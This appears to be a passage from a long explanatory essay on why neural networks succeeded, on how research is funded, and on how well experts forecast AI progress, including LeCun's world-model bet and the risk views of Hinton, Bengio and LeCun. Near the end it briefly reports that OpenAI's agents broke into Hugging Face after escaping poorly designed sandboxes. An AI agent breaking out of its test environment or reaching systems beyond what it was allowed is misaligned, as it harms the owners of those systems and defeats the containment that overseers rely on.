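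Nvidia seemed slow to see this from Toronto. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the company's cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and it refused. But Andrew Ng recalls in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO* (2026) that Huang welcomed his early push to train networks on graphics chips and gave his teams at Stanford and Google resources for it.

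Without ImageNet and CUDA, a funder that had backed only Hinton's group would have had much less to show in 2012. One reader of the Understanding AI article commented that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components didn't work until someone combined them. That is a fair defense of researchers who avoided neural networks in 2000, but it doesn't excuse those who concluded from the failures that the method itself was flawed, as Hinton says many did.

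Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available computers and software, and that a better idea can lose because it doesn't. Neural networks fared poorly for decades on processors that did one calculation after another, then succeeded when chips built for video games happened to suit them. The industry has since designed its chips around these networks, which makes other kinds of ideas slower and more expensive to test. One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, which Hinton proposed later and which run poorly on current chips.

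If Hooker is right, a neglected idea may perform badly because it is unsound or only because it is early, and a funder can't tell which from its results alone. Datasets and general-purpose tools partly solve this problem because they can help ideas that nobody has thought of funding yet. Li and Huang, for example, didn't have to guess correctly about neural networks for their work to help the field.

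### Counting the failures

The larger problem with the argument is survivorship bias. People remember Hinton's persistence because he turned out to be right. Essays about funding seldom mention researchers who persisted just as long with an idea that failed.

AI in the 1990s had several other groups of outsiders, including artificial life researchers, who tried to produce lifelike behavior from self-reproducing programs. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook ranked artificial life, broadly defined, beside symbolic AI and connectionism as one of the three main approaches to AI. It had charismatic advocates and the support of an institute, but it fizzled as a discipline. A funder who wanted to back dismissed ideas about intelligence in 1996 could easily have chosen artificial life over neural networks.

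Advocates' devotion to a neglected idea is weak evidence that the idea is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a field has 100 neglected ideas, of which 5 are sound. Devoted advocates back all 5, but they also back 80 of the 95 unsound ones. A funder who picks an idea at random has a 5% chance of finding a sound one. Picking only among the 85 ideas with devoted advocates raises that chance to 5 in 85, or about 6%. Because every sound idea has devoted advocates, a historian who studies only the successes will overestimate how well devotion predicts success.

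Those odds may still be good enough. If each grant costs $10 million, backing all 85 ideas costs $850 million, and the program breaks even if each of the 5 successes adds $170 million in value. If half of each success's value would have arrived anyway through other funders, each has to be worth $340 million. Deep learning has been worth many times either amount. But such successes may be rarer than 5 in 100. If only one idea in 1,000 succeeds and the same share of unsound ideas find advocates, a single success would have to cover about 840 grants, or $8.4 billion.

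A funder can also look for better signs than devotion. Suppose 4 of the 5 sound ideas already work in some narrow practical use, but only 8 of the 80 unsound ones do. Choosing among those 12 raises the chance of picking a sound idea to one in three. Neural networks showed this sign in 2004, because banks had been using them to read checks for years. There was also a specific proposed explanation for their failures elsewhere, too little data and computing power, which could eventually be tested as computers got cheaper. According to Do, Hinton offers young researchers a similar filter: they should look for something people are doing wrong, and not give up the belief "until you understand why you are wrong". The second half of this advice is the useful part, because it requires researchers to keep listening to their critics.

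The fairest test of CIFAR's judgment would compare all its programs, including the little-known ones. CIFAR has at least one other prominent success. Two of its researchers, Gilles Brassard and Charles Bennett, received the 2025 Turing Award for founding quantum information science. Success in two fields is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of good judgment unless we know how the other programs fared.

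### Evidence from biomedical grants

Economists have tested the part of the argument about patience on more than one case. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Anyone it drops gets two more years of reduced funding. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is shorter, funds a particular project, and stops if the agency doesn't renew it.

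The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and were funded mostly by NIH grants. Because HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, the economists gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

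After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published almost twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as would be expected from the comparison. They also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, adjusted for age. Their topics moved further from their previous work. The increase in flops is the most convincing part of the result, because failures should have become rarer if HHMI had merely picked rising stars. We would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists had started to take larger risks.

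The study can't separate the effect of patient funding from the effects of other things HHMI provides, such as more money and prestige. It is good evidence for long grants, which are one half of the lesson people draw from CIFAR. It is weak evidence for the other half, backing people whose fields have dismissed them, because HHMI gave freedom to scientists whose fields already admired them.

### LeCun's new bet

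LeCun is betting against the majority again. He left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which predict how a physical situation will change and how a given action would affect it.

In LeCun's method, one network turns each moment of a video into a short description in numbers, and a second network predicts the next description from the current one. Neither redraws the picture, because most of it is unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver, for example, needs to know what the other cars will do but can ignore the leaves moving in the wind. The main difficulty is that the first network could give every picture the same description, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so the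 training has to prevent this. The method differs from his 2007 pretraining, which scored a description by how well a decoder could rebuild the image from it.

LeCun himself compares the current focus on language models to the neural network winter. He told Mitchell that scientific communities get stuck in "very deep local minima", as neural networks' critics once did, and that language models are now "sucking the air out of the room". At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called the industry a monoculture. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued that the laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk doing anything different.

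The comparison holds for the crowding but not in other respects. The hand-designed vision systems of 2011 had almost stopped improving, while LeCun concedes that language models are already superhuman at translation and some coding. AMI is also well funded. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. That is about a hundred times what CIFAR committed to NCAP for a decade. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) calls AMI one of the best-capitalized contrarian bets in AI. AMI also isn't the only company working on world models, since Li now runs another, World Labs.

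AMI's funding also comes with different expectations from CIFAR's. CIFAR's fellows kept their university posts and did not have to deliver a product, whereas AMI's investors have bought shares and will eventually want a return. LeCun describes similar commercial pressure at Meta. By his account, its research laboratory had many years of freedom until 2025, when a new unit drew it into short-term work and there was talk of restricting what it could publish.

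LeCun's record is mixed, but it is a reason to take the bet seriously. He spent at least ten years trying to make systems learn by predicting video, and was right that prediction would become the main way to train AI. But it succeeded first with text, which he admits surprised him. Related methods that compare descriptions instead of pixels have since worked well on still images. LeCun told Mitchell that classifiers built on them now beat those trained entirely on labeled pictures. As in the worked example, these results are a sign of the bet's promise that goes beyond his devotion to it.

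AMI has shown little so far. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI vice president as saying the company is in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss products, though AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Most of the published evidence comes from LeCun's wider circle. Tech Times reports that papers from late May supported the approach but found current models brittle.

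In the most striking claim, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported on October 29 that a small model had learned a better representation of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026). In November, NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a model LeCun had worked on with university colleagues. It corrects itself while planning if, for example, the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected, which addresses the kind of brittleness that worried people in May. None of these research results is yet comparable to AlexNet's victory on a test that the rival camp had accepted. But AMI is only about a year old, and NCAP had been running for eight years when AlexNet won.

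## What the episode shows about scaling and forecasting

### Two bets from 1995

AMI's investors are betting on which approach to AI will win, much as researchers did when they chose between neural networks and SVMs. In 1995 two of those researchers, Larry Jackel and Vapnik, made two bets in writing. Jackel ran the Bell Labs department where Vapnik and LeCun worked. Hinton showed the document to students in his 2012 course.

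Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Understanding meant a theory that gave conditions for success and limits on the error. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory in 2000, and in 2005 companies and a few stubborn researchers were still using neural networks. Hinton says both men were wrong to focus on theory, because slow computers and small datasets were holding the networks back.

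Both men knew the current results as well as anyone. That same year they had coauthored *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995) with Le Cun and others, which compared the rival methods on handwritten digits. But they did not mention in either bet how fast computers or datasets would grow. Vapnik still came close, and would have won if he had bet that the leading conferences would lose interest in neural networks by 2005.

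AlexNet did not change Vapnik's mind about what counts as knowledge. Lipton (2015), in *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*, describes a talk in which Vapnik argued that real knowledge comes only from understanding the mathematics, and challenged the audience to define deep learning. When people mentioned the brain, he asked whether they knew how it worked. His view of science is coherent, but it was a poor guide to which technology people would use.

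### Keep scaling, or look elsewhere?

Hinton's explanation, that the old methods started working once they had enough data and computing power, suggests that researchers should keep adding more of both. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generalized this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps only at first. General methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech and vision.

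The independent writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI released GPT-3, which has about 3,000 times as many weights as AlexNet. A model that learns to predict text first picks up spelling and common phrases. After that, it can reduce its error only by learning harder things, such as facts and steps of reasoning. Gwern therefore expected larger models to gain abilities that nobody had designed.

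Language illustrates Sutton's point. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Hinton said it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", meaning none put in by people. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes a researcher who heard Hinton speak at Berkeley in 1981 and who also considers computing power the biggest reason neural networks finally worked, ahead of ImageNet and improved algorithms.

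A forecaster in 2000 who expected scaling to work would still have had to choose which method to scale. One useful clue was how each method's computation grew with the amount of data. A standard SVM with a kernel compares every training example with every other, so the table of comparisons has 3.6 billion entries for MNIST's 60,000 images and 1.44 trillion for ImageNet's 1.2 million. For a neural network, the computation in one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of images. Vision researchers could avoid the table by using simpler SVMs on hand-designed features, but then extra data could not improve the features.

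AlexNet is also an imperfect example of Sutton's lesson, because its convolutional layers build in human knowledge about images. The network needed both scale and a design that could use it.

LeCun instead concludes from the winter that a field can settle on one approach and stop looking at the alternatives. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

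Sutton's lesson is about which methods improve with more computing power, and LeCun's is about how a field divides its attention. The two conflict only if scaling language models will be enough.

### What the models of 2026 can tell us

We can now check several of LeCun's claims against language models. One is that they make too many mistakes, which accumulate over a long task. The arithmetic holds for a system that never corrects itself. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

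The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors stay uncorrected. If the system corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, makes a similar point in *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* interview with LeCun. Krishnan says newer models can try many options before settling on an answer.

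Measurements by the evaluation group METR support Krishnan. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If we count each minute of a three-hour task as one step, a model with an 80% success rate leaves a fatal mistake uncorrected only about once in 800 steps.

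In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun also argues that companies train models on experts' answers, but there are infinitely many possible questions. A model that looks brilliant may therefore give nonsense when a question is unlike those in its training data. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd. Companies could not have trained models on the answers to these problems, because nobody had solved them before.

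LeCun's partial reply, in a discussion with Manyika, is that systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second component to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He adds that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so such a system can check its own answers without human help. This explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and coding. But his reply also weakens his criticism of the industry, because the leading companies now build systems of this kind. If language models need search and automatic checking to reach human level, that is no reason to think the companies are taking the wrong approach.

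LeCun's claim remains open for the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, but pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the talk in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A computer can check a million attempts at a proof, since each is either right or wrong, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again a million times in the same kitchen. Its cameras also record many details that nobody can predict.

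LeCun also argues from the amount of data that children take in by sight. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model.

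The comparison shows that there are large sources of data besides text, but not that human-level intelligence requires video. Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and children born blind grow up as intelligent as others. The leading models train on images as well as text, so a limit on systems that learn only from text may not apply to them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that current methods don't lead to true intelligence. But he told the *Times* that they are increasingly useful in lucrative areas such as coding, and that LeCun's alternative is unproven. A fair test would be whether a robot can learn an unfamiliar household job with about as much practice as a person needs, and which kind of system does so first, since success in mathematics can't settle that question for either side.

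### Was Yudkowsky wrong, or only early?

While Hinton's group was reviving neural networks, outsiders often praised them as the next big idea in AI. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning that AI could kill everyone, mocked neural networks in *The "Outside the Box" Box* as the stock answer of people who wanted to sound original. He wrote that "this cached thought has been around for three decades" and still hadn't produced general intelligence.

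He returned to the subject in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008). He said that thirty years without success did not by itself prove anything, but asked people at least not to call neural networks "the new revolutionary idea in AI".

After neural networks came to dominate AI, readers argued online about how badly these posts by Yudkowsky had aged. His defenders said he had been mocking a marketing slogan. Neural networks were already an old idea in 2007, and they needed faster computers and new designs to do what today's models do. One defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had written enthusiastically about a robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons.

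His critics replied that this example counted against him. The robot's builders had copied its neurons from biology and knew what each one did, whereas modern networks develop their own workings through training, and nobody fully understands them. The critics also quoted passages where he had doubted the whole approach. In one, he wrote that a standard network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. In another, he imagined someone building a large, brain-like network and expecting intelligence to emerge: "And nothing happens. Why should it?"

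Gwern defends Yudkowsky on the main point, saying he never denied that neural networks could work. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky objected mostly that they were opaque and would be very hard to make safe, and he has admitted getting the timing wrong. In a 2008 paper that supports part of this account, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over the decades but that their users can't tell how they reach decisions.

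The critics are probably right that he did not expect the technology to succeed. People who think an idea is right but early can usually say what is missing, as Hinton eventually did with data and computing power. But in the passages that readers quoted, he asks why anyone should expect a network to become intelligent at all. One of his defenders eventually conceded that the posts are evidence against his judgment of which research would work. His separate complaint about opacity has held up much better.

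### Who saw it coming

Many others shared Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks. In a 2023 comment, Gwern recalls how unimpressive they were in 2008, when even Schmidhuber, their most enthusiastic promoter, had little to show beyond contests with handwritten digits. Gwern thought neural networks had to work eventually, because human brains are neural networks, but assumed success was very far off.

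Gwern thinks everyone except Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, misjudged the prospects of deep learning or its timing. Legg expected it to take off and reach human level in the mid-2020s. About half of his reasoning was a projection of how fast computers would improve, and the rest was excitement about neuroscience discoveries that he thought would reveal how the brain works. Gwern says most of DeepMind's brain-inspired research has since been forgotten or abandoned, and that its leading systems look nothing like a brain.

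The roboticist Hans Moravec also relied on the growth of computing power. In a section heading in *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted human equivalence in forty years, which would be 2028. Yudkowsky has cited Moravec as wrongly predicting human-level AI for 2010. A reader who checked the book objected that Moravec expected only that a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power by 2010, and that he mostly discusses the 2030s. Gwern rates Moravec's record as pretty good, but says he gave too little attention to training and expected too much of robots.

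Both men did better than most by extrapolating computing power, which Jackel and Vapnik left out of their bets. But choosing forecasters after the fact brings back survivorship bias, and Legg's example shows that a good forecast can rest partly on a bad reason. If we had trusted him in 2010 because he understood where AI was going, we might have invested in the neuroscience.

### Scoring the latest forecasts

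It is fairer to score forecasts that people recorded before the outcome. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030. On a test of competitive programming he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that.

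Most of the other forecasters did worse. In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

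Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the early scores. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if it keeps doubling, it will next reach 8% rather than 6%, then 16% and 32%, until it has to level off near the top.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville judged that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and thought they might be the wrong tool, a view he soon had to revise. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents now hold five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting tournament. His mistake resembles the one Hinton saw in the 1990s, which was to treat a system's current weakness as a limit of the method.

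Still, not every forecast was too cautious. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by August and counted four as missed. All four were too optimistic, such as the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are very few, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

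AI researchers have also been too optimistic in the past. LeCun told the audience at Brown that for 70 years AI had always been much harder than researchers thought. The hopes for neural networks around 1990 are a good example. He expects that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Todd's results are better evidence about the present because they are recent and quantitative, but they cover one period of unusually fast progress, and dozens of forecasts that missed for the same reason should count as only one or two surprises.

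### Should we trust those who were right?

Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most experts dismissed them before and were wrong, which seems like a reason to listen now. In December 2024 Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within thirty years. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI that has no goals of its own. In October 2025 both signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

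LeCun has the same record but reaches the opposite conclusion. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls him the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks. He told her he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that warnings from company leaders are destructive and frighten the public.

One could weigh the disagreement among the three by counting votes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each is right about such questions 70% of the time, that their judgments are independent, and that we start out undecided. A two-to-one vote then leaves us 70% confident in the majority, the same as asking one expert. The real gain in confidence is probably smaller, because three friends who have worked together for decades don't judge independently. We also have no reason to assume that the 70% applies to questions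 about catastrophe.

Their success shows that they understood which technique could work, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict how fast it would spread or what people would do with it. Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 is one of the four missed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger. LeCun expected prediction to succeed with video before text. Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks and now gives a warning even more severe than Hinton's, so being right about neural networks doesn't distinguish those who fear AI from those who don't.

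LeCun's doubts about language models only partly explain why the three disagree, because he told Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will eventually match humans in every domain. He must also believe that people will be able to control them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that they had done exactly what people asked of them, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test their models.

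He may be right about the cause. But his argument is reassuring only if companies build better sandboxes before they have much more capable agents, and we can't tell from the history of neural networks whether they will.
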